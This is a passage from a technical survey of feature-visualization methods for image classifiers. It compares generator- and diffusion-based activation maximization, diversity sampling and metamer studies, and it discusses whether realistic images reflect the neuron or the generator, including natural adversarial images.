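The search repeats four steps while the weights of both networks stay fixed:

1. Draw the image G(c) from the current code.
2. Run it through the network under study and read the neuron's activation.
3. Compute the gradient back through that network to the pixels, and then through G to the code.
4. Adjust the code, and reset any value outside the range from 0 to 3σ to the nearest limit, where σ is that value's standard deviation over the codes of real photographs.

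The last step matters because G was trained only on codes that come from photographs. Given an extreme code, G can produce an image that looks nothing like a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues report that limiting the code values improved the images substantially.

An image for CaffeNet has 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 colour values, but a code has only 4,096. The images G can draw therefore form a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions, which has no volume in pixel space. If we count every pixel array equally, as in the digit experiments, G's images have a total weight of zero. We can weight codes instead, but the answer then depends on how we choose the codes. Fixing the activation typically leaves 4,095 free directions, so restricting the search to G's images removes most kinds of noise but still allows many different images.

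The images also depend on which layer the code comes from. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained to reverse four layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave coherent objects. They suggest that each value in a convolutional code describes only a small region, so the search has to adjust many regions separately, with no overall guide to whether the picture should show one robin or four. A value in a fully connected layer can describe the whole picture.

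The same generator worked well for a network that classified scenes instead of objects but had nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet. Image quality fell for GoogLeNet and fell further for a 50-layer ResNet. The generator may suit networks similar to the one it inverts, or gradients may pass less easily through deeper networks. Comparing two architectures with this method is risky because a blurry picture may reflect a poor fit with the generator.

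Nguyen and colleagues chose the λ, step size and number of steps that produced the best pictures. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its picture was, so a recognizable picture is not evidence that the search reached a high activation.

### Three forces in one update

DGN-AM often returns nearly the same picture from different random starts. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept drawing close-ups against a green background, although photographs of cardoons vary much more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017), tried to get more variety by treating the search as sampling. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class y is

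p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x).

The first factor measures how plausible x is as an image, and the second is the classifier's confidence in the class. A sampler can move towards images where the product is high by repeating

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a generic realistic one, the ε₂ term raises the class probability, and the noise helps the sampler explore. To study a hidden neuron, we replace the class probability with a term for that neuron's activation.

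Several older methods are special cases of this formula. An unconstrained search has ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0, so nothing keeps it near real images. An L2 penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped p(x). DGN-AM uses a p of the same shape, but over codes instead of pixels. Like the unconstrained search, it adds no noise, which helps explain why its images lack variety.

Nobody has a formula for p(x), but the update needs only its gradient. Nguyen and colleagues estimate this with a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove a small amount of random noise with variance σ². R moves a noisy image towards a more probable one, so the difference between its output and its input points in the direction in which the probability rises:

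∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ².

A denoiser applied to pixels modelled images poorly and explored them slowly. A separate denoiser for codes explored faster, but its images were about as limited as DGN-AM's. The best version used the generator itself as the denoiser. It generates an image from the code, runs the image through the part of the classifier that produces codes, and moves the old code towards the new one. The generator tends to map an unrealistic code to a realistic image, so the new code is more realistic.

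The best version weighted plausibility by ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, class probability by ε₂ = 1 and noise by ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. With so little noise, it is practically an optimizer, whereas a true sampler would need noise matched to its step size. It also weights plausibility and class probability unequally, and omits the usual step that rejects some moves to correct for errors. Its varied images help find different things that activate a neuron. But if it draws twice as many dog faces as human faces, the realistic inverse set doesn't necessarily contain twice as many.

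For a hidden unit known as a face detector, the method found human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. However, a strong prior did not eliminate fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some unrecognizable pictures still got high scores for the requested caption.

### Guiding a diffusion model

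A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and then decodes the final latent into pixels. A text prompt influences every step. Stable Diffusion was trained on a large collection of captioned images, so it can generate a much wider range of images than the ImageNet generator used by DGN-AM.

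Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, treat the whole denoising process as one generator. They use a version with no randomness after the start, so the image depends only on the initial latent z_T and two sets of vectors that represent text. C contains the prompt, and ∅ stands for an empty prompt, which the model uses to strengthen the real prompt's effect. To maximize a neuron's activation a, they solve

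maximize over z_T, C and ∅: a(D(z₀(z_T, C, ∅))),

where z₀ is the final latent and D is the decoder. C and ∅ can differ at every denoising step. The gradient runs back through the entire process, which would take too much memory to store, so the computer recalculates intermediate results when it needs them.

The same procedure can also minimize a neuron's activation, and comparing the minimized and maximized results can help identify what affects the activation. Other researchers had labelled one ResNet50 neuron as a misleading cue for the class "fiddler crab", and Augustin and colleagues linked that neuron to sand.

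Augustin and colleagues also searched for images that one classifier assigned to a class with high confidence and another did not. A classifier based on CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". They then looked for real images of spoons on wooden tables, and the classifier made the same mistake. This kind of check is possible with a realistic image because a person can describe it and look for similar photographs, which they can't do with high-frequency noise.

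DiffExplainer also guides a diffusion model, but searches only over the prompt. Its prompts are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replace them with actual words, which restricts the search further. DEXTER works as follows:

1. Write a sentence with one or more blanks.
2. Let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, choose a word for each blank. The search influences the choice through a few adjustable vectors placed before the sentence.
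3. Have Stable Diffusion draw the completed sentence.
4. Run the picture through the network under study, and use the gradient to adjust the vectors.

Choosing a word is a discrete step, so it normally has no useful gradient. DEXTER instead uses the Gumbel-softmax, a mathematical substitute that selects a single word but still passes a gradient back. The gradient was often too weak after such a long chain of steps, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second goal, which rewards BERT for predicting the word with the best average result so far.

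DEXTER needs no images from the classifier's training data. It also makes pixel-level adversarial patterns practically unreachable, because the search can change the picture only by changing words. But a neuron may respond to a particular texture that no short phrase describes, and DEXTER could then only show an object that happens to have it. In a comparison with 100 participants, people favoured DEXTER for meaning and context, but DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour.

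### Starting from a steered image

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, study features inside a diffusion model, so the model that supplies the realism is also the one under study. They compare individual channels of one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to separate the concepts mixed together in a layer's activations. Their method has four main steps:

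1. Find up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most active on the training images.
2. Steer the model by artificially increasing the feature while the model draws a picture.
3. Convert this picture to a latent and use gradient ascent to raise the feature's activation, running the search separately for each of the chosen denoising steps.
4. Decode the result into an image.

Penalties keep the latent's values mostly between −3 and 3, with an average near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, because other values were rare in the decoder's training. The search also uses random shifts and frequency scaling. Without the steered picture as a starting point, the search still produced high-frequency noise for every channel and feature tested.

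A starting point doesn't rule out any image. It works because the search tends to stop at a nearby maximum, which makes noise-like maxima harder to reach. The choice of starting point could also determine the result in advance, since the steered picture already reflects the feature's effect on the model. For one sparse-autoencoder feature, the final images consistently showed diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right. The steered pictures had no consistent diagonal structure, so the search must have added it. For another feature, one of the three searches returned plain images resembling the starting picture, so that search had added little.

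In this study, the diagonal feature's activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use. Two ordinary channels reached 14.3 and 11.7, compared with normal ranges of 3–5 and 2.5–3.5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the channels' unclear pictures as adversarial maxima, but count the clear diagonal pictures as strong evidence about the feature. Both kinds of picture produce activations about three or four times normal, so activation alone is not a reason to treat them differently. The better evidence for the diagonal feature is that the training images that activate it also share a diagonal composition.

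### Asking for different images

Repeating a search many times is an unreliable way to find everything that activates a neuron. Cadena, Weis and colleagues show this in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), using a model of a complex cell, a type of cell in the visual cortex. The cell responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. One position activates it slightly more than the rest, and four of six searches found the same image. The searches therefore barely revealed the cell's most important property, that position hardly matters.

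Their solution is to optimize a whole batch of images together, maximizing

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards high activations. The second favours natural image patches, using PixelCNN++, a model that assigns a probability to each patch. The third rewards the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by their activations in the preceding layer. Cadena and colleagues try successively larger values of λ and keep the largest one for which the average activation stays above 90% of the maximum.

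Cadena and colleagues use the smallest distance between images because a large average distance doesn't guarantee good coverage. The possible positions of the stripes form a circle, since shifting the pattern by a full cycle returns it to its starting point. Suppose we place six images on a circle of radius 1. The mean squared distance between pairs is 2.4 whether the images are evenly spaced or split into two groups of three at opposite points. The smallest distance is 1 when they are evenly spaced and 0 when they are grouped, so it identifies the arrangement that covers the circle. The tie in mean squared distance is enough to make the average unreliable, although Cadena and colleagues claim that the two groups would score higher on average distance.

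In one layer of VGG-19, this method increased the smallest distance by a factor of at least two for every unit, and by up to 100 for some, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. It could not do this in the same architecture with random weights, so the units had learned to ignore certain differences. Some responded to a texture wherever it appeared, and others to a shape even when it was slightly deformed. Ordinary activation maximization would have shown only one or two examples of each.

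### Sampling a range of activations

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also ask for varied images, but let the investigator choose the activation. They combine the PPGN generator G with an encoder E, the part of CaffeNet that turns an image into 4,096 numbers at layer fc6. For n codes, the goal is to

maximize Σᵢⱼ ‖E(G(cᵢ)) − E(G(cⱼ))‖² subject to z₁ ≤ f(G(cᵢ)) ≤ z₂ for every i.

The sum rewards differences between the images, and the bounds define the inverse set. Optimizing hundreds of images together would be slow and need too much memory, so the sampler works in two stages.

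In the first stage, it creates 10 seeds:

1. Run 10 random images through E to get starting codes.
2. Use gradient descent to increase the distances between the resulting images, with a penalty for activations outside the target.
3. After every 100 gradient steps, update the penalty and make it ten times as strong.
4. Stop as soon as all 10 images meet the activation requirement.

This usually took about four rounds, or four minutes on one graphics processor. The target for the seeds is the middle of the range, which leaves room to move in both directions.

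In the second stage, the sampler moves around inside the range. Each gradient step pushes the 10 images away from each other and from the previous samples, while the penalty pulls back any that leave the range. After each step, the sampler saves the images that are inside the range, and it repeats this until it has 500. The remaining 490 images would have taken 49 steps if every image had stayed inside the range, but some fell outside, so it needed about 85.

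The published formulas replace the two bounds with the condition z₂ − f(G(c)) ≤ z₂ − z₁, which simplifies to f(G(c)) ≥ z₁ and so enforces only the lower bound. Stopping early may keep the activations from rising too far, but a reimplementation should check both bounds before saving an image.

The 500 images are also not independent. Each is one gradient step away from an earlier image, so they form about 10 connected paths. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compared this shortcut with full optimization for 100 images. Full optimization took about 13,000 gradient steps, while the shortcut took around 400 to find the seeds and fewer than 35 for the other images. They thought the two sets of images looked similarly varied.

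### Why the encoder is necessary

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán tried measuring distances directly between codes, without E, for the volcano unit and the same activation range. The codes developed very large positive and negative values, and the images had big white spots and barely looked natural.

This is unsurprising given the formula, because the distance between two codes can grow without limit as their values become more extreme, even if the images don't become more different in any useful way. With the encoder, extreme values help only if they change the image in a way that affects E's output, and Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán suggest that this keeps the codes within a reasonable range. DGN-AM addresses the same problem by limiting each code value directly. Both methods therefore need a constraint on the codes, as well as a generator, to produce realistic images.

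The encoder distance term is also necessary. When all the codes started from the same random vector and the sampler only had to satisfy the activation bounds, the images were nearly identical. Adding the distance term made them noticeably more varied.

### What a range shows that a maximum hides

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compared their 500 images with PPGN images for three class outputs of CaffeNet. The figures are mean distances between pairs of images, measured with E:

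| Class output | Activation range for the sampler | Inverse-set sampler | PPGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 50–60 | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon | 40–50 | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 40–50 | 5.83 | 4.79 |

The sampler's images were on average 16% to 22% further apart than PPGN's. But the sampler's objective rewards distance in this same encoder, so the comparison favours it. PPGN also had no fixed activation range, so some of the difference could come from activation levels. And a few well-separated clusters could produce a high average, as in the circle example. The pictures are more informative, and include lava flowing through water with no volcano visible and toilet rolls in different numbers and packages.

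For the volcano unit, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán repeated the process at six activation levels. Volcanoes appeared at both the lowest and highest levels, but lava and smoke increased with the activation. A single image that maximized the activation would show an eruption with plenty of both, and we could not tell from it whether a quiet volcano would also activate the unit.

The face detector described earlier, a hidden unit in the layer conv5, is an even clearer example. Its images are mostly human faces at activations of 170 to 200 and furry dog faces at 260 to 300. PPGN had produced both kinds for what is probably the same unit, but without showing which kind went with which activation. If, for example, a face added 180 to the activation and fur added another 90, the maximum would be a furry face at 270, and we might wrongly conclude that the unit detects dogs. Images from the lower range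 would show that a human face alone produces a substantial response.

Samples at several activation levels therefore provide some of the information that, as Geirhos and colleagues proved, a neuron's extremes can leave out. But they don't show how common each kind of image is at a given level, because the samples depend on the seeds, the paths and the generator. Dog faces might also produce activations between 170 and 200, even if they don't appear often in the samples. We could check by running photographs of human and dog faces through the network and comparing their activations.

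The sampler can also bound the activations of several neurons at once, which gives images from the intersection of their inverse sets. When Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán required both the face unit and the "toilet paper" output to be highly active, the images had a face in the middle. Such images can show how two responses combine even if no photograph in the dataset produces both.

### The methods compared

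The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they assume about real images. "Real images needed" includes images used to train a generator, even if the investigator can download the generator already trained.

| Method | What it constrains | Real images needed | Control of activation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | The strength of each frequency | A collection for the average spectrum | Maximizes it | No diversity term |
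| VITAL | The mix of activations in several layers | References for each neuron | Indirect, through the references | No diversity term |
| Cadena and colleagues | Image probability, through a penalty | Training set of PixelCNN++ | Average above 90% of the maximum | Rewards the smallest distance |
| DGN-AM | Images from a generator, with limited codes | Generator's training set | Maximizes it | Low |
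| PPGN | Images from a generator, with a learned prior on codes | Generator's training set | Favours high values | Higher than DGN-AM |
| Inverse-set sampler | Images from a generator, with an activation range | Generator's training set | Range chosen by the investigator | Rewards squared distances in the encoder |
| DiG-IN | Images from a diffusion model | Diffusion model's training set | Maximizes or minimizes it | No diversity term |
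| DEXTER | Images that a diffusion model draws from a short sentence | Diffusion model's training set | Maximizes it | No diversity term |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | The starting image and the range of the latent | Training images of the diffusion model and sparse autoencoder | Maximizes it | Several random starts |

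## Does the realism come from the network or from the generator?

The realism comes from both. In the experiments that separate them, the network mostly determines what a picture shows, while the generator supplies much of its coherence, colour and texture. But a generator can add objects that the neuron ignores, and using one does not rule out adversarial images. Recordings from monkeys confirm that synthetic images can drive real neurons very strongly, but they do not show which parts of the images matter.

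### What a generator adds by itself

A generator trained on photographs tends to produce realistic images even when the neuron responds to something simple. Suppose a neuron responds only to the amount of red in an image. An unconstrained search could return a plain red square. A search with a generator might return a bowl of strawberries, and we might wrongly conclude that the neuron detects fruit.

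Nguyen and colleagues discuss a similar case in their DGN-AM paper. They argue that if an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to use the grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so the grass may have come from the generator.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let x₁ be the amount of lawn mower in an image and x₂ the amount of grass, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the plausibility of an image follows a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly lawn mowers and grass go together. The most plausible image with activation a is then

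x* = a · Σw / (wᵀΣw).

For an activation of 1, this gives the following amounts of lawn mower and grass:

| Neuron's weights (mower, grass) | Generator with correlation 0.8 | Generator with no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −0.5) | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.8, −0.4) |

Grass has no effect on the neuron with weights (1, 0), but the generator that learned the correlation still produces plenty of it. With weights (1, −0.5), grass lowers the activation, yet this generator still produces more grass than average, while a generator without the correlation produces less than average. The two generators produce the same picture only for the neuron that responds equally to both features.

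In this model, we can find out what the generator added by replacing it while keeping the neuron fixed. We can also keep the generator and change the network, or edit the grass out of the picture and measure the activation again.

### A generator built from the network under study

It is harder to tell whether the realism comes from the network or from the generator when the generator is built from the network that contains the neuron. In the inverse-set sampler of Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, the generator G reverses CaffeNet's fc6 layer, and the encoder E is CaffeNet up to that layer. Most of the neurons they study are also in CaffeNet.

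For a class output, we can write out the consequences. Let h be the part of CaffeNet that computes the class score from the fc6 activations, so that f(x) = h(E(x)). Training pushes G to draw images whose fc6 activations match the code, so for codes like those of real photographs, E(G(c)) ≈ c. Then

f(G(c)) = h(E(G(c))) ≈ h(c).

The sampler is therefore roughly looking for a code whose score under h is in the chosen range, and G turns that code into a plausible picture. A code has far fewer numbers than an image has colour values, so G must fill in the missing detail from what it learned about photographs. Any detail that doesn't affect the fc6 activations can't affect the "volcano" score, so we can't learn anything about that neuron from it.

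The encoder also limits the variety of the samples. If two images look different to people but produce the same fc6 activations, the sampler measures the distance between them as zero, so including both does not increase the measured variety. Yet both belong to the neuron's inverse set, and the difference between them does not affect the neuron's activation.

This argument is weaker for the face detector, because it is in a layer before fc6, so its activation does not depend on fc6. The approximation also fails for extreme codes, which produced the white spots in the experiment without an encoder.

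Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also tried a variant of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. They sampled images that gave its "gas station" and "phone booth" outputs activations between 40 and 50. This removes part of the circularity, because the neurons under study have different weights from G and E. But they show only example pictures, so we can't tell how much the generator contributed. They point out that any good generator could replace G, and say they chose this one to make the comparison with PPGN fair.

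### Changing the network

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether DGN-AM's pictures reflect the neurons or the generator. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each to distinguish 2,000 classes. Half of these were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered versions of the same images. To make the altered images, they cut each image into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third.

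They then visualized all three networks with the same generator. Neurons for ordinary classes often produced coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. Neurons for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator had learned from normal photographs, but its bias toward them was not strong enough to override what the neurons responded to.

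Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the overall structure in CaffeNet's pictures does not come from the generator, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The first network was trained to distinguish a whole bird from the same bird cut into quarters, which rewarded sensitivity to overall structure. CaffeNet was never trained to make that distinction. The experiment shows that DGN-AM can reveal a neuron's preference for whole objects when it has one, but CaffeNet's neurons may not have one.

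Training a network only on cut-up images would be a harder test. Its neurons would never have to distinguish cut-up objects from whole ones, so if DGN-AM still produced whole objects, the generator would be the likely source of that realism.

The same problem affects an experiment on pictures that lack a whole object. For many dog classes, DGN-AM drew patches of fur instead of a standing dog. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with such pictures and moved the typical whole-object photographs of each into a new class. When they trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes, the pictures for the new classes showed entire school buses and standing terriers. But this network, too, had to learn to tell typical views from untypical ones.

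They also suggest that neurons give untypical pictures when typical views are rare in the training data. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed a typical view, compared with 49% of those of bramblings, a bird whose neuron did give pictures of the whole animal. The pattern is not perfect, because the figures for "cup" and "joystick" were almost the same (18% and 19%), but only the "joystick" neuron usually gave a typical view.

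Comparing one network at different stages of training gives cleaner evidence, because the generator stays the same. Early in training, pictures for the "swimming trunks" output showed people against a blue ocean. At around 300,000 training steps, they gradually changed to show the clothing itself. That change must have come from the network, apart from any randomness in the search.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained one network on 10% of the ImageNet photographs and another on 25%, until each classified all of its training photographs correctly. Their accuracy on new photographs was 20.2% and 31.5%, compared with 57.4% for a normally trained network. The pictures generated for these networks were worse than the normal network's but still recognizable, so a recognizable picture doesn't show that the network has learned its task well.

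The most extreme control would be an untrained network with random weights. A generator with limited codes might still produce plausible objects for it, and those objects would reflect only what the generator had learned. The partly trained networks come close to this control, but they had already learned something about images. Cadena and colleagues used random weights as a control for their method, but they were testing how varied the images could be, not how realistic.

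One of DGN-AM's most convincing results concerns motion, which the generator had no information about. Nguyen and colleagues used the generator, which could produce only single images, to synthesize 160-frame videos for a network that recognizes human activities. The videos jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that the network's classification did not depend on frame order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed.

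### Changing the generator

Nguyen and colleagues also kept the neurons fixed and changed the generator. Only the generators that used codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects, so whether a picture showed a whole object depended on the generator as well as the neuron. The neurons might still have preferred whole objects that the search could not assemble from convolutional codes. But recognizability did not correlate with activation, so there is little sign that the neurons generally preferred recognizable pictures.

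For hidden neurons, DGN-AM and an older method often agreed on what a neuron detected, but DGN-AM's colours and textures looked more realistic. The older method used a smoothness penalty and started from averages of real images. Because the two methods' constraints differ so much, the features that appear under both probably come from the neuron. The improvement in colour and texture probably comes mostly from the generator.

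A generator can also hide a feature that it draws badly. DGN-AM produced poor faces of people and animals, even for neurons that the older method showed to be face detectors. We might have concluded from DGN-AM's pictures alone that these neurons responded to something vaguer.

Real photographs can serve as another check. For a network trained to classify scenes, other researchers had highlighted the regions of photographs that activated each hidden neuron and asked people to describe them. DGN-AM's pictures mostly led to the same descriptions. They also showed that one neuron, which people had labelled a detector of television screens, responded to people on television as well.

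Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, compared generators more systematically. Their method, XDream, doesn't need gradients, so it also works on real neurons. It works as follows:

1. Start with 20 random codes and have a generator draw an image from each.
2. Show the images to the neuron and record its responses.
3. Create 20 new codes by combining pairs of old ones, favouring those with strong responses, and randomly changing some of their values.
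4. Repeat for 500 generations, or 10,000 images in total.

For one CaffeNet output, the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs gave an activation of 40.55, while XDream's best image reached 72.42. Xiao and Kreiman then tried eight generators, each trained to reverse a different layer of CaffeNet, as well as a direct search over pixels. They tested these on three layers of CaffeNet and on the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, a different architecture.

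Most generators based on the fourth convolutional layer or later reached similar activations and did better than those based on earlier layers. The direct pixel search did badly, except on neurons in CaffeNet's second layer, where it worked about as well as the generators. This suggests that a generator helps the search find strong stimuli for later layers, and that the generator doesn't have to be based on the layer under study.

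However, the comparison covers only how strongly the images activated the neurons, and two generators could reach the same activation with very different pictures. All eight generators also came from CaffeNet, so similar pictures from them would not be independent evidence. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that such generators may work unusually well because they represent images in much the same way as the networks under study. They propose trying BigGAN, which doesn't use a classifier's features, and the coordinate-based networks that Nguyen and colleagues had used to make fooling images with regular patterns.

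In another test, Xiao and Kreiman kept the generator and changed only the random starting codes. The final images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes. This rules out the starting codes as the main source of these features, but the generator could still be the source.

Their results also show that a generator doesn't always produce a realistic object. The image that most strongly activated CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" output had features that resembled loudspeakers but showed no real object. When the search drives a neuron's activation far above the levels that photographs produce, it can reach images that the generator would rarely produce by itself.

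### One network, three verdicts

The choice of constraint can also change what researchers conclude about the network as a whole. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues used hand-built constraints instead of learned ones. They tested whether networks ignore the same differences between images as people do, using metamers, which are images that match a target photograph's activations, here in the layer just before the output.

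Starting from random pixels, they used gradient descent to minimize

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x),

where g(x) is the list of activations in the chosen layer, x_t is the target, and λ sets the weight of the regularizer R. They compared three options for R:

- **None:** R is zero, so the search only has to match the activations.
- **Human-leaning:** the search penalizes large pixel values and abrupt changes, and uses blurring, Fourier coordinates and small random transformations.
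- **Adversarial:** the search is rewarded for images that look different from the target.

For each network, they selected 100 targets and calculated how many metamers looked more like the target than like the random starting image. To make this comparison, they used LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance. They averaged the results over four versions of LPIPS. These are the scores for some of the networks:

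| Network and training | Data | None | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normal | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50, normal | ImageNet | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
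| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |

Changing the regularizer can change how closely the same network appears to match human perception. Without a regularizer, the adversarially trained VGG16 seems to share almost nothing with human perception, but with the human-leaning regularizer it scores 41.4%. The gap between the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and InceptionV3 also shrinks, from 40 percentage points to about 14.

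The three results are compatible. One photograph can have many metamers, some that look like it and others that look like noise, and each regularizer leads the search to a different part of this set. None of the scores measures the share of all metamers that look like the photograph.

LPIPS ranked the networks in roughly the same order as people did but greatly underestimated how often people saw a resemblance to the target, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Nanda and colleagues had three people judge the 100 metamers of each network, but only for metamers made without a regularizer. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people said that 99.5% looked more like the target than the starting noise, whereas LPIPS gave 53.6%. For the normal ResNet-50, the figures were 5.3% and 0.4%.

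The scores also varied between the four versions of LPIPS. For the normal ResNet-50 with the human-leaning regularizer, the standard deviation between versions was 26 percentage points, larger than the average score of 16.3%.

The adversarial scores are even harder to interpret, because Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS both to make the images look different from the target during the search and to score them afterwards. LPIPS is itself based on a neural network, so the search may partly have found images that LPIPS rates as different from the target but people would not. The published examples do look very different from their targets, but finding out how often people agree with LPIPS would require a survey.

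Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regularizer, because the human-leaning regularizer makes networks look more similar to people than they are. Searching without a regularizer also biases the result, because leftover starting noise makes it look more like the starting image. Nanda and colleagues found that other starting images generally led to similar scores, but this doesn't remove the bias if those images were also noise.

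They also used random noise as targets. The human-leaning search failed to reconstruct these because it removes the fine detail they consist of. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that MACO has a similar limitation, since a visualization may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

### Adversarial images that a generator can draw

Restricting the search to realistic images does not exclude adversarial examples either. Researchers often describe natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within pixel space. Most adversarial changes move an image off this surface, so a generator limited to the surface would exclude them. But *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also reports adversarial examples on the surface. The researchers found them even when they had to approximate the surface with a VAE-GAN, a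 type of generator.

These examples resemble ordinary mistakes more than hidden noise. The paper finds that networks that resist them also do better on new images, and that training on them can improve a network's accuracy. If feature visualization returned such an image, the image would show a real weakness of the network, though not necessarily the concept the neuron seems to represent.

Diffusion models can also produce images that look natural but contain a hidden adversarial pattern. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) report that using an ordinary classifier to guide a diffusion model towards a class typically produces a coherent picture that doesn't show the class, although the classifier readily assigns it to that class. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region with a high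 score. Adversarial examples often lie extremely close to natural images, so they satisfy both.

This is a serious problem for feature visualization, because methods such as DiG-IN also send gradients from a classifier into a diffusion model. A faint pattern on top of a realistic beach could activate the neuron, but a person looking at the image would naturally assume that the sand or the water does.

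NatADiff tries to avoid such patterns and produce natural adversarial images, which mislead a classifier through their visible content. For instance, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the ocean may fail to recognize a shark lying on sand. To make a picture of a burger that a classifier calls a banana, NatADiff combines several techniques:

- It guides Stable Diffusion mainly with the prompt "burger", but also gives some weight to the prompt "banana and burger".
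- It adds the classifier's gradient for "banana", calculated from several transformed copies of the picture so that fragile patterns tend to cancel out.
- It adds noise back at some stages and repeats them, which gives the diffusion model a chance to correct unnatural results.

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each experiment and tested them on nine classifiers. In the following results, ResNet-50 supplied the gradients, and the attacks with a diffusion model aimed for a wrong class similar to the true one. The last column is the average over the other eight classifiers:

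| Images | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Photographs with tiny alterations (PGD) | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| Diffusion with ordinary classifier guidance | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 64.3% |

The tiny changes made by PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, hardly affected the other classifiers. Those classifiers misclassified NatADiff's images much more often, so the errors on these images must depend less on quirks of ResNet-50. This fits the idea that the images' visible content causes many of the errors.

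However, the table probably overstates the effect. Collins and colleagues compare ordinary classifier guidance to a tiny alteration because it changes the pictures so little, yet the other classifiers got 38.9% of the guided pictures wrong. Tiny alterations to photographs raised their errors by less than two percentage points. Much of the 38.9% may therefore come from Stable Diffusion, whose pictures could be hard to classify even without an attack. Unguided Stable Diffusion pictures would be a better baseline than photographs.

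An image also counts as an error if the classifier disagrees with the class in the prompt. But if Stable Diffusion produces a picture of mostly a banana for the prompt "banana and burger", then "banana" is a reasonable answer. Human judgments of the pictures would help separate these cases from real mistakes. Collins and colleagues report that visible flaws inflated the success rate in some attacks on ViT-H, a large vision transformer.

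To check whether a visualization activates the neuron through its visible content or a hidden pattern, we can look for real photographs with the same content and see whether they also activate it. If they don't, the hidden pattern is a more likely explanation. Augustin and colleagues did this check with spoons on wooden tables.

### Showing the images to real neurons

Researchers can run a check that does not depend on CaffeNet, the network behind the generator, by showing synthetic images to an animal and measuring whether its neurons respond. These neurons learned from the animal's own experience, so they share neither weights nor training data with CaffeNet.

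Xiao and Kreiman designed XDream for such experiments. They report that in earlier work with Ponce and colleagues (2019), XDream produced images that drove neurons in macaque visual cortex more strongly than a large set of natural images did. A generator based on CaffeNet can therefore find strong stimuli for a system it was not built from.

The neuron's response shows that the whole image is effective, but not which parts matter. If a generator always draws fur around a pair of dark spots, a neuron that responds only to the spots will still respond strongly to the furry image. Experiments on real neurons therefore need the same controls as those on artificial ones, such as using a different generator or removing the fur. A similar question applies to Wang and Ponce's level sets for monkey neurons when they include only images that one generator can produce.

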